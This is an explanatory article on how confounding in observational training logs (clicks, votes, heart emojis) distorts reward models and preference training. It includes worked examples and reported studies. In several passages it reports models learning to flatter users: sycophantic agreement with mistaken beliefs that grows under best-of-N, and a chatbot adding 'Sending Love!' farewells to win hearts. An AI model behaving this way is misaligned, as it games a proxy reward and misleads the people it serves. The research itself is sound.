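# Confounding in observational logs used as training data: how hidden factors distort learned preferences, and how to detect and correct it

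## What confounding in a training log is

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so the two vary together whether or not one causes the other. In *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their statistics textbook, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) give the standard example of ice cream sales and violent crime. Both rise in hot weather, so closing ice cream shops would not reduce crime.

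The same problem affects language models when companies train them on records of past texts and how people responded to them. A news site logs how many readers clicked each headline, and a rental platform logs which listings were booked. An observational log is a record of this kind in which nobody assigned the texts at random. Editors and hosts chose the words for their own reasons, and those reasons can also affect the response. A model that learns from such a log may pick up features that accompanied success without contributing to it.

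Companies use logs anyway because they already have abundant records of old content and its results. Randomised experiments on text are expensive and often infeasible, as Loghmani (2025) notes in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) found thousands of datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face that pair a text with a numerical response, but fewer than 50 that offer two candidate texts with one marked as better. In many of those thousands, a researcher assigned the texts to paid annotators at random, which avoids the confounding present in records of what people chose to read.

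### From log to training signal

Some developers train a reward model on the outcomes themselves. A reward model predicts how good a response is, and its score then serves to train another model, the one that writes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, labelled replies from Meta's chatbot 1 if the user had attached a heart emoji and 0 if not, and fitted a classifier to a million labelled examples. Only about 0.1% of replies drew a heart, so the team raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10%. The writing model then goes through reinforcement learning: it generates texts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring texts more likely. In the usual form of this procedure, training looks for the model π that maximises

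E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where x is the prompt, y the text that π writes in reply, and r the reward model's score. KL measures how far π has drifted from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of drifting. Nothing in the formula depends on why texts of a certain kind did well in the log.

Other developers convert scores into preference pairs, each with a better and a worse text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this with Stack Exchange answers in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added one point if the questioner had accepted it. Answers with negative votes scored −1. Each pair consisted of two differently scored answers to the same question. This produced 5.8 million training pairs, and a similar rule for Reddit comments produced 1.1 million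 more. A reward model can learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that text A beats text B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the writing model directly on the pairs.

Pairing helps by holding some circumstances fixed. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took old advertisements that had run with several texts but the same image, title and targeting criteria, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred. A reward model trained only on single texts and their click-through rates was worse at ordering similar texts than one trained on the pairs. Jiang and colleagues do not attribute the gap to confounding, and a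 pairwise objective may just suit ranking better. Factors that differ within a pair can still confound the comparison. For example, two answers to one forum question are posted at different times, and as Loghmani observes, the earlier one may collect more views and therefore more votes.

### What happened and what would happen

The treatment, T, is whatever someone wants to know the effect of. It can be a whole text, one feature of a text, or the model that wrote it. The outcome, Y, is the recorded response used as the training signal. When the treatment is a feature that a text either has (T = 1) or lacks (T = 0), two averages look alike but can differ widely. E[Y | T = 1] is the average outcome among texts that had the feature. E[Y | do(T = 1)], where "do" marks an intervention, is the average outcome if someone gave every text the feature. Pearl and colleagues explain that looking only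 at texts with the feature narrows the view to part of the log and changes nothing in the world. Imposing the feature, however, changes the system that produced the log.

The causal effect of the feature is how much the outcome would change if we set the treatment by intervention and left everything else as it was, except what the treatment itself changes. Averaged over all texts, this effect is E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)].

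The distinction hardly matters for plain prediction. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, observe that a smoker's yellow fingertips may predict gum disease, so a dentist can use them to estimate risk. Cleaning the fingertips would not protect the gums. A reward model fitted to a log is also a predictor, and it estimates E[Y | T]. But a writing model chooses the text, which is an intervention, so its success depends on E[Y | do(T)]. Most of the trouble with observational logs comes from using E[Y | T] in place of E[Y | do(T)].

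Statisticians also express this idea with potential outcomes. Every rental listing has an outcome Y(1) that would follow if its title included the word "affordable" and an outcome Y(0) that would follow if it did not. The average causal effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], but the log contains only one of the two outcomes for each listing. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, stress that this missing outcome makes causal inference harder than ordinary statistics, and impossible without assumptions about how the data arose. Lin and colleagues extend the notation to whole texts, with Yᵢ(x) as the response reader i would give to text x. They define the aim of training as finding the model whose texts would get the best average response if random members of the population received them.

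An arrow diagram, formally a directed acyclic graph, sets out the assumptions. Each arrow runs from a possible cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. For the rental listings the diagram has three arrows:

price → word, price → booking, word → booking

Hosts of cheap places are more likely to write "affordable", guests book cheap places more, and the word may also have some influence of its own. Price is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment (the word) and the outcome (the booking). It creates a second route between them, called a back-door path, which runs backwards from the word to the price and then forwards to the booking. An intervention is represented by deleting every arrow that points into the treatment. If the platform decides which titles carry the word, without regard to price, only the arrow from word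 to booking still connects the two. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it asserts that there is no influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one.

### The word "affordable"

In an example from Loghmani, a rental platform trains a model to write listing titles. In the platform's log, titles with the word "affordable" get more reservations, perhaps only because cheap places do. The numbers below are invented to show how far apart the two averages can be. The log holds 1,000 cheap listings and 1,000 luxury ones.

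| | Titles with "affordable" | Booked | Titles without it | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 800 | 224 (28%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Luxury | 100 | 8 (8%) | 900 | 108 (12%) |
| All | 900 | 232 (25.8%) | 1,100 | 168 (15.3%) |

Among cheap listings, titles with the word had a booking rate 2 percentage points lower than titles without it, and among luxury listings 4 points lower. In the bottom row, which combines both groups, their rate is 10.5 points higher, so anyone who looked only at that row would conclude that the word raises bookings. The total reverses both comparisons because cheap listings made up 89% of the 900 titles with the word but only 18% of the 1,100 without it.

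To find the average under intervention, give both columns the same mixture, the one in the whole log. Half the listings are cheap, so if every title carried the word, bookings would come to ½ × 28% + ½ × 8% = 18%. If no title carried it, they would come to ½ × 30% + ½ × 12% = 21%. At equal price the word costs 3 points. This calculation is a simple case of adjustment, the comparison of texts at equal values of the recorded confounders. With Z for the confounder, the general formula is

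E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ E[Y | T = t, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values z. The raw average is the same sum with P(Z = z | T = t), the mixture found among texts that happened to have the feature, in place of P(Z = z). That one substitution accounts for the whole 13.5-point swing.

If the 900 listings with the word had gone without it, 252 of them, or 28%, would have found guests at the rates in the right-hand column. With the word, only 25.8% did, a loss of 2.2 points. But most of those 900 listings were cheap, which gave them a 12.7-point advantage over the other 1,100 before anyone wrote a title. Subtracting the 2.2-point loss from that advantage gives the 10.5 points in the bottom row.

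We can call the 3-point loss a causal effect only under three assumptions, which we cannot confirm from the table. The first, called unconfoundedness or ignorability, is that among listings of equal price, hosts' use of the word is unrelated to how well their listings would have done with or without it. This would fail if, for example, hosts of cheap flats in bad locations used the word more often than hosts of other cheap flats. The second, overlap, is that each treatment had some chance of occurring in every circumstance compared. If no luxury listing had used the word, we could not have computed the 8% from the log. The third, consistency, is that the outcome in the log is the one that would have followed if someone had imposed the same treatment. This rules out hidden versions of the treatment and spillovers from one unit to another. Spillovers are a serious worry here because listings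 compete for the same guests, and a word that helps one listing stand out may do nothing once every listing uses it.

Feder and colleagues derive the formula from these conditions in three steps. By the ordinary rules of probability, the average potential outcome E[Y(t)] equals the average of E[Y(t) | Z] over all values of Z. Unconfoundedness lets us replace E[Y(t) | Z] with E[Y(t) | Z, T = t], because at a given price the listings that received treatment t are no different from the rest. Consistency then lets us replace Y(t) with the recorded Y, and overlap ensures that there are records to average. This kind of argument, called identification, shows that a causal effect could be computed from the available kind of data if there were unlimited amounts of it.

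All this depends on having the price. A hidden confounder is one that is missing from the log or withheld from the model in training, and the second case is easy to overlook. A rental platform knows what its listings cost, but if its engineers fit a reward model to titles and bookings alone, the model gets only the bottom row of the table. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) makes this point about systems that choose what to show each user. Common engineering practices introduce hidden confounding there by discarding some of the information that led to a recommendation, even though all of it is on record and hidden confounding should be impossible. Loghmani gives a hypothetical example for the rental platform, in which the model is asked for a title for a luxury riverside property and offers "Affordable log chalet – perfect for solo travelers".

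Confounders can be traits of the people who respond, as well as properties of the thing the text describes, such as price. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, consider chatbot users who write their own prompts and then judge the replies. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw replies full of jargon, and they also like detailed replies more than other people do. If the log does not show who is an expert, jargon will look more popular than it would be with a general audience. Lin and colleagues give a more harmful example, in which people who use hate speech are both more likely to read it and more likely to rate it well. If those ratings were used to train a model to stop producing hate speech, some of the hate speech in the training data would be marked as good.

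### Four things that resemble confounding

Random noise is the easiest to tell apart from confounding, because more data reduces it. If 20 people see a headline and three click, the 15% click rate may be luck. The 10.5-point gap in the table has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A log a hundred times as large with the same proportions would cut the error to about 0.2 and leave the gap at 10.5. A large confounded log therefore gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Bashir and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, a pattern that recurs year after year in large, representative samples. Income and education explain the pattern, but repeating the study only confirms that it exists.

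A mediator is a factor through which the treatment affects the outcome. For example, a vivid headline may bring in newsletter subscribers by getting more people to open the article. Comparing only headlines with equal numbers of opens would remove that part of the effect. Mediators can look exactly like confounders in the data. Suppose the hosts had chosen the word "affordable" first and then set a price to match, and nothing else influenced both the word and the bookings. Every number in the table could stay the same, but the correct answer would now be the raw gain of 10.5 points, because imposing the word would also lower the price. Pearl and colleagues work through the same reversal with a drug trial, where an analyst should adjust for the patients' sex, which influenced who took the drug, but not for their blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug had changed. No calculation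 on the table can show whether the effect is a gain of 10.5 points or a loss of 3, so an analyst has to know how hosts set prices, or at least whether the price came before the title.

A collider is a common consequence of two factors, and restricting the data to certain values of it creates a correlation between them. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students for academic ability, sporting ability or both. Among those admitted, the two abilities correlate negatively, even if they are unrelated among the applicants. Selecting posts for a forum's front page can have the same effect. Suppose a forum has 400 posts, 100 for each combination of funny or not and accurate or not, and the front page shows every post that is funny, accurate or both. Half of the 200 funny posts on the front page are accurate, compared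 with all of the 100 unfunny ones. A reward model fitted to experts' accuracy ratings of front-page posts would learn to mark down jokes. Failing to adjust for a confounder causes bias, whereas with a collider the bias comes from adjusting for it or, as with the front page, from using a sample that was already selected on it.

Colliders are also the reason the definition of a confounder has to mention influence. Statisticians traditionally looked for any pre-treatment variable that correlates with both treatment and outcome, and VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain why that is inadequate. Suppose the rental platform gives awards, which guests never see, to hosts who write well or keep attractive homes. Writing skill affects the title and the home's attractiveness affects bookings, so the award correlates with both. But the award influences neither,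 and comparing listings with the same award status would create a link between title and booking where none existed. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) discusses such "bad controls", variables that move an estimate away from the truth when included. VanderWeele and Shpitser's own definition is stricter than "a factor that influences both". It requires a pre-treatment variable to belong to some set that is sufficient to remove the confounding, where no smaller part of that set would be enough. Price meets both definitions in the rental example.

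A real causal effect may still not be worth having if the outcome is the wrong goal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. A text that earned clicks by overpromising would still have caused them. Loghmani's "Causal Goodhart" describes the opposite failure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. In the causal version, the measure may be exactly what the company wants, such as bookings, but the bookings are attributed to the wrong features in the log.

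The two failures can be hard to separate in practice. When Han and colleagues trained too hard on the heart score, their model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Affectionate farewells may elicit hearts, or users may leave a heart whenever a pleasant conversation ends, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to different versions of the model, and the version with the most weight on the heart score received 28% more hearts than the version with none. Random assignment rules out confounding in that comparison, so the training as a whole did cause more hearts, but the test does not isolate the effect of the farewells or show whether hearts are the right target. Proper refusals of unsafe requests received lower heart scores because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team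 relied on a separate safety reward to counter the problem.

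## How a confounded log becomes a learned preference

If the rental platform's reward model were trained without price data, it would favour the word "affordable", even though the word reduces bookings when prices are equal. Fitting the reward model turns this confounded comparison into a score. Training the writing model against that score can then turn a small difference in score into a large change in what it writes.

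### What the raw difference contains

E[Y(0) | T = 1] is the booking rate that listings with the word would have had without it. Adding and subtracting this quantity splits the raw difference into two parts:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = { E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 1] } + { E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] }

The first bracket is the word's effect on the listings that had it, the 2.2-point loss found earlier. The second is the baseline difference, which statisticians often call selection bias. It is the 12.7-point advantage those listings would have had without the word. A log without prices shows only the sum, 10.5 points, and it would show the same sum if the word had raised bookings by 10.5 points and the groups had started out equal.

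The effect on all 2,000 listings was −3 points, slightly worse than −2.2, because the word does more harm to luxury titles and few of those carried it. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, derives a version of the split that starts from this overall effect:

raw difference = overall effect + baseline difference + (1 − π) · (effect on the treated − effect on the untreated)

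π is the share of units that had the treatment, here 45% of the listings. The word would have lowered the outcome for the other 1,100 listings by 3.6 points, so the last term is 0.55 × (−2.2 + 3.6), or about 0.8. The sum is −3.0 + 12.7 + 0.8 = 10.5.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. In the textbook's example, a doctor knows how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only those who would gain. Ventilating all ten would add an average of 0.6 years, yet the ventilated patients live an average of 0.4 years less than the others, because without ventilators they would have lived 4.8 years less. An editor who saved the most vivid headlines for articles that would otherwise flop could leave a similar pattern in a click log, and a reward model trained on that log would score vivid headlines lower even though they increased clicks.

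### The omitted-variable formula

For linear models there is a compact expression for the bias. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for statistical software of that name, compare the regression an analyst would like to run with the one the data allow. Leaving out the constant and any recorded factors, the two are

Y = τT + γZ + error  (full)

Y = τ_res T + error  (restricted, without Z)

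Suppose that Z differs by δ on average between texts with the feature and texts without it. Then Z equals δT plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with T, and substituting this into the full regression gives

τ_res = τ + γδ

The bias is γδ, where γ is the confounder's association with the outcome and δ is its association with the treatment. In the rental log, let Z be 1 for cheap listings and 0 for luxury ones. Cheap listings make up 89% of the titles with the word and 18% of the others, so δ is 0.71. Regressing on both price and word gives a γ of 18.7 points and a τ of −2.7. (τ is −2.7 instead of −3 because least squares puts more weight on the price band where use of the word varies more.) The bias γδ is therefore 13.2 points, and adding it to τ gives 10.5 again.

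A hidden factor causes no bias in this model if either γ or δ is zero. Otherwise, the log overstates the feature's value when they have the same sign and understates it when their signs differ. In the hate-speech example from Lin and colleagues, both terms are positive, so the ratings overstate how well a general audience would receive hate speech. Reward models are far from linear, but *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to machine-learned models, where limits on how much the omitted factors could explain still bound the bias.

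### Why more data does not help

The bias γδ does not depend on sample size, so it makes up most of the error in a large log, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett note. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng calculates that about 2.3 million election survey responses on support for Donald Trump were only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400, because whether people answered was slightly related to whether they supported him. Meng's bias comes from selection into the survey, but the same arithmetic applies to a confounded log. With the invented rental figures, even an infinitely large log would misestimate the word's effect by 13.5 points. A randomised trial on 34 listings, half of them with the word, would have the same mean squared error.

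Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested in simulation whether more training data helps. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each of two tasks the larger cube always had the same colour during training. They then swapped the colours and counted how often a reward model still preferred the correct run. When they increased the training comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, a standard model's accuracy rose from 57% to 69% on one task and from 67% to 77% on the other. Guessing would give 50%. They attribute the limited improvement to extra samples reinforcing the wrong cue. The model may have improved because the two tasks used opposite colours, so only size predicted the preferred run in both. When each comparison came with a stated reason, such as one cube being larger, the better of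 their two methods reached 91% and 92%.

Annotators' biases can also persist in the learned reward. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour conventional responses even among equally correct ones, and more preference data may not remove this tendency, because even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

Adding rows to a log doesn't correct confounding, but adding columns can help if they record the confounder. Even a very detailed log may not be enough. In *Close Enough?*, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the results of 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook using two non-experimental methods and more than 5,000 features describing each user. Neither method performed well.

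### Why good predictions do not reveal the problem

Developers usually check a reward model on records held back from training. Those records come from the same log and share its confounding, so a model that relies on the confounding will pass. On the rental platform, suppose two predictors see only whether a title contains "affordable". The first predicts the raw booking rates, 25.8% with the word and 15.3% without it. The second predicts the rates under intervention, 18% and 21%. On a large held-out part of the log, the first has a mean squared error of 0.157 and the second 0.162, so a developer using this check would choose the first, even though it has the direction of the effect wrong.

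Loghmani encountered this problem when choosing how strongly to penalise large weights in a model of headline clicks. A penalty of 18,000 gave the lowest error on held-out log data, but a penalty of 50,000 gave the best ranking of headlines in randomised tests.

Much larger failures are possible once a system optimises the learned reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 pairwise preferences. The models ordered between 93% and 98% of unseen pairs correctly. Robots trained on these rewards did badly compared with robots trained on the true ones:

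| Task | Correct on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards nevertheless gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones. In most recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction was correlated with success. The reward model learned to reward this movement even when it carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This error came from a gap in what the runs covered rather than a hidden common cause, but a confounded reward model can fail in the same way. Held-out accuracy measures performance on texts like those in the log, but optimisation moves the writing model towards texts that the log seldom contains.

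### How training enlarges a small reward

The training objective introduced earlier rewards high scores and charges a price β for drifting from the reference model. For a single prompt, the task is to choose probabilities p(y) for the possible texts y that maximise

Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

The solution is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / C

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To confirm this, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β · ln( p*(y)/p_ref(y) ) + β · ln C. Putting this expression for r(y) into the objective reduces it to β · ln C − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p. KL is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best choice.

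Suppose a feature adds a fixed amount s to the reward and the texts with and without it are otherwise alike. The optimum then multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(s/β). Take s = 0.1, which in the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a feature that wins 52.5% of comparisons, and a reference model that uses the feature in 10% of its texts:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of texts with the feature |
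|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A larger β slows the spread of useful features as well as spurious ones, and it cannot correct a reward that has the wrong sign. Suppose the rental platform used booking rates as rewards, set β to 0.1, and started from a model that put "affordable" in 45% of titles, as the hosts did. The raw reward of 0.105 would raise that share to 70%, while the correct reward of −0.03 would lower it to 38%.

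DPO has the same optimum. It trains the writing model with β · ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) in place of the score r(y) in the Bradley–Terry formula. The preferences in the pairs, again divided by β, then determine the probabilities directly.

### The Monday experiment

Loghmani tested whether a real training run would amplify a feature that could not have influenced anyone. The data came from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum about university life, where answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions show a similar weekly pattern, and their scores rise and fall with their view counts, which suggests that traffic matters more than writing quality. Loghmani had no view counts for individual answers, so he could not check this directly.

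Loghmani kept questions with several answers and discarded long texts, which left 33,194 answers to 14,319 questions. About 15% of the answers were posted on a Monday, and Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of each. Readers had already voted, so the phrase had no effect on the scores. The day of posting was the confounder by design, because it determined which answers got the phrase and may also have influenced their votes.

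Loghmani trained SmolLM2-Instruct, a small language model with 360 million parameters, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the answers to 5,000 questions, which teaches the model to imitate those answers. The second was DPO with β at 0.1, on 11,886 pairs in which the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. Loghmani trained each version five times and had every trained model answer 3,000 new questions five times each.

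| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

After imitation training, about one answer in seven was "Happy", roughly matching its share of the data. Preference training then raised that rate by more than half. Loghmani reports that both increases under DPO are statistically significant, but the tests treat the 25 runs per version as independent when they came from only five trained models.

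The formula for the optimum allows an idealised prediction of this result, which Loghmani does not make. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 51.9%. If this whole advantage is attributed to the phrase, the phrase's reward is the log-odds of winning, ln(958/887) = 0.077. Dividing by β gives 0.77, which multiplies the odds by e^0.77 = 2.16. Starting from 13.7%, the predicted share is about 25%, compared with the 21.2% that Loghmani observed. A win rate of 51.9% is therefore enough to account for a rise of this size.

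The same calculation fits "Monday" less well. It predicts a rise from 9.1% to about 18%, but the word reached only 11.8%. Most of the increase in "Happy" had no matching increase in "Monday", so the models were not simply repeating the planted phrase more often. Loghmani does not explain the difference, but real training stops short of the optimum, and a small model may learn the first word of a phrase better than the rest.

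Chance could account for the original imbalance. If Monday answers were as likely to lose as to win, the gap between wins and losses in 1,845 pairs would have a standard deviation of 43. The actual gap was 71, or 1.65 standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Many pairs also share an answer, which makes such a gap even more likely. The experiment therefore shows that training amplified a correlation, but not whether Monday traffic created it. In a much larger log, an imbalance due to chance would become negligible, but DPO would continue to amplify one caused by traffic.

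### When a feature spreads and how far

The calculation above treats texts with and without the feature as otherwise alike, which is rarely true. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Let q be the feature's share under the reference model, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among the reference model's texts with the feature, and m₀ the same average among those without it. Training to the optimum changes the share by

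q · (1 − q) · (m₁ − m₀) / C

The feature spreads if m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when the reference model almost never or almost always produces the feature, which limits the change. When β is large, the feature spreads if texts with it have a higher average reward than texts without it. When β is small, a few extreme scores can determine the outcome. Suppose every text without the feature scores 0.1, while 99% of texts with it score 0 and 1% score 1. The feature has the lower average reward, and at β = 1 training makes it rarer. At β = 0.1, m₁ is about 221 and m₀ about 2.7, so the feature spreads. A feature with a harmless average score can therefore still spread under stronger optimisation, when β is smaller.

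Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N candidate answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Their theory assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, but sycophancy changed in the predicted direction without either.

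Best-of-N sampling can amplify even a tiny reward for a feature if the candidates differ in little else. When 10% of candidates have the feature and nothing else separates their scores, choosing the best of 16 produces the feature 81% of the time. In practice, other differences between candidates weaken this effect.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that training with a KL penalty can push a majority preference towards 100% even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If 60% of people prefer style A to style B, the correct difference in reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the reference model used both styles equally often, the optimised model would write in style A 98% of the time with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, and 60% of the time with β at 1. Confounding affects which features earn a reward, but the strength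 of optimisation affects how often the model produces them, so nearly uniform output does not prove confounding.

Counting only which of two texts a reward model scores higher can also exaggerate a preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a preference dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of two responses was a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. The paper then tested models on responses rewritten so that the two versions differed mainly in whether they used a list, and the models preferred the list 89.5% of the time. Part of that increase comes from counting wins without measuring the difference in scores. If being a list added just 0.64 (the log-odds of 65.5%) to a text's score, the list would win every comparison between otherwise identical texts. People asked about the rewritten pairs also mostly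 preferred the lists, so the models' preference may be sound.

Jargon is a more worrying case. Annotators had chosen the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other had none. But on the rewritten pairs, the reward models' preferences differed from those of most human judges more than half the time, mostly because the models favored jargon more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models may treat jargon as a sign of quality if it tends to accompany good answers in the training data. Adding technical terms to an answer breaks that link because it doesn't improve the answer.

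## Listing the hidden factors in a log

An analyst can correct for a confounder only if someone has thought of it. A hidden factor has no column in the log, so the list of hidden factors has to come from knowledge of how the log was produced. A good way to start is to ask what determined which text appeared, who saw it and who responded.

On the rental platform, hosts wrote their titles knowing the price and location, a search algorithm determined which guests saw each listing, and the guests who booked had dates and a budget in mind. In a chatbot's log, the user's prompt, the earlier messages and the version of the model shaped each reply. Usually only that user saw the reply, and very few users reacted.

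Each answer goes into the arrow diagram. A factor gets an arrow to the text if it could have changed the wording, and an arrow to the response if it could have changed the response other than through the wording. A factor with both arrows is a confounder. A sunny weekend that keeps readers away but doesn't affect the headlines gets only the arrow to the response, so it adds noise without bias.

The analyst next checks when the factor took its value. A factor set after the text appeared may be a mediator or a collider, and adjusting for it could add bias. The analyst then checks whether the factor is in the log and whether it is an input to the reward model.

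### People who do not respond

Few users rate chatbots, and those who do are unusual. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system where quality was 34% by a plain average of the ratings and 83% by a corrected estimate. If responding had depended only on satisfaction, dissatisfied users would have had to respond nine to ten times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap. The bias in who responded varied more than 28-fold between types of interaction.

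The 83% figure is an estimate, and such estimates depend heavily on outside knowledge. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset where they knew the true quality. Their method's estimates were off by 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough information about how often users respond. Without that information, the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and willingness to respond fit the same counts.

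The effect of silence on training depends on how developers treat it. If they drop every reply that drew no reaction, the sample includes only replies that users responded to, and both the text and the user's mood can influence whether a user responds. This is the same collider problem as on the forum's front page. If they count silence as a failure, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, the outcome partly reflects the user's habit of responding, so anything that influences both this habit and the text is a confounder.

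Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the recorded outcome as a product. With L for liking a reply and A for being inclined to act on it, a user copies the reply only if both equal 1:

Y = L · A

People often copy good answers to factual questions into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, even one they enjoyed. Suppose a log holds 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 conversational replies, and users like 60% of each. They copy half of the factual answers they like and 2% of the conversational replies they like. Half of the factual answers are numbered lists, compared with a tenth of the conversational replies, and the list format does not affect what users like or copy. Users would still copy 25% of the lists and 11% of everything else, so a reward model that could not distinguish the two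 kinds of conversation would learn to favour lists.

### The usual factors

The same few hidden factors are possible confounders in most text logs. The table shows how each could plausibly affect both the text and the response, and what a developer would need to record.

| Factor | Route to the text | Route to the response | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and traffic | Writers, topics and model versions change | More people are there to click or vote | Time of posting, number of views |
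| Display position | A ranking system puts some kinds of text first | People notice what they see first | Position, and the ranking score behind it |
| Topic or task | Factual questions draw lists, role play draws emotional language | Users react more often in some tasks than in others | Task, and the response rate for each task |
| Stage of the conversation | Greetings, clarifying questions and farewells come at different points | Users often react at the end | Turn number, the user's latest message |
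| Expertise and mood | The user's messages steer the reply | Users judge by their own standards and feelings | User history, sentiment before the reply |
| Choice of model | Each model has its own style | The taste that led to the choice also affects the rating | Who or what chose the model |

Time is easy to overlook because a log may span many versions of a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots that play characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement grew over the nine months after launch, but the paper does not attribute all of the growth to better models. The product also changed. When one version began generating images on request, a randomised test found a 1.7% gain in the share of users active in a given period, compared with text-only chat. Someone who pooled the log across versions could credit the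 newer models' writing style with a gain that came from the images.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that even when people see only two replies side by side, they may systematically value the one on the left more highly. This position effect only adds noise if a coin toss decides which reply goes on the left, but it becomes a confounder if the newer model's replies always go there. Analysts can often correct for it when the log records where each reply appeared.

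Users can also choose the model themselves. In an example from *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), a reader who likes concise prose picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries more favourably.

### Users who write their own prompts

Expertise reaches the reply through the prompt. In the diagram that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw for their example of medical experts, one arrow runs from the user to the prompt and another from the user to the judgement:

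expertise → prompt → reply, expertise → judgement

If the platform assigned prompts to users at random, a user's expertise would no longer affect which prompts they got. Experts and novices would still judge replies differently, but neither group would tend to see more jargon. The average judgement of a jargon-filled reply would then reflect the whole population instead of the people who tend to ask for such replies.

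If a chatbot sees only the prompt, this bias arises only when a model pools different prompts. The chatbot's replies to the same prompt don't depend on who sent it, so expertise cannot confound a comparison of those replies. But users seldom send identical prompts, so a reward model has to combine what it learns about jargon from thousands of different ones, and experts wrote most of the prompts that drew jargon. If the chatbot remembers its users, their expertise also affects its replies directly, and even comparing replies to identical prompts does not remove the confounding.

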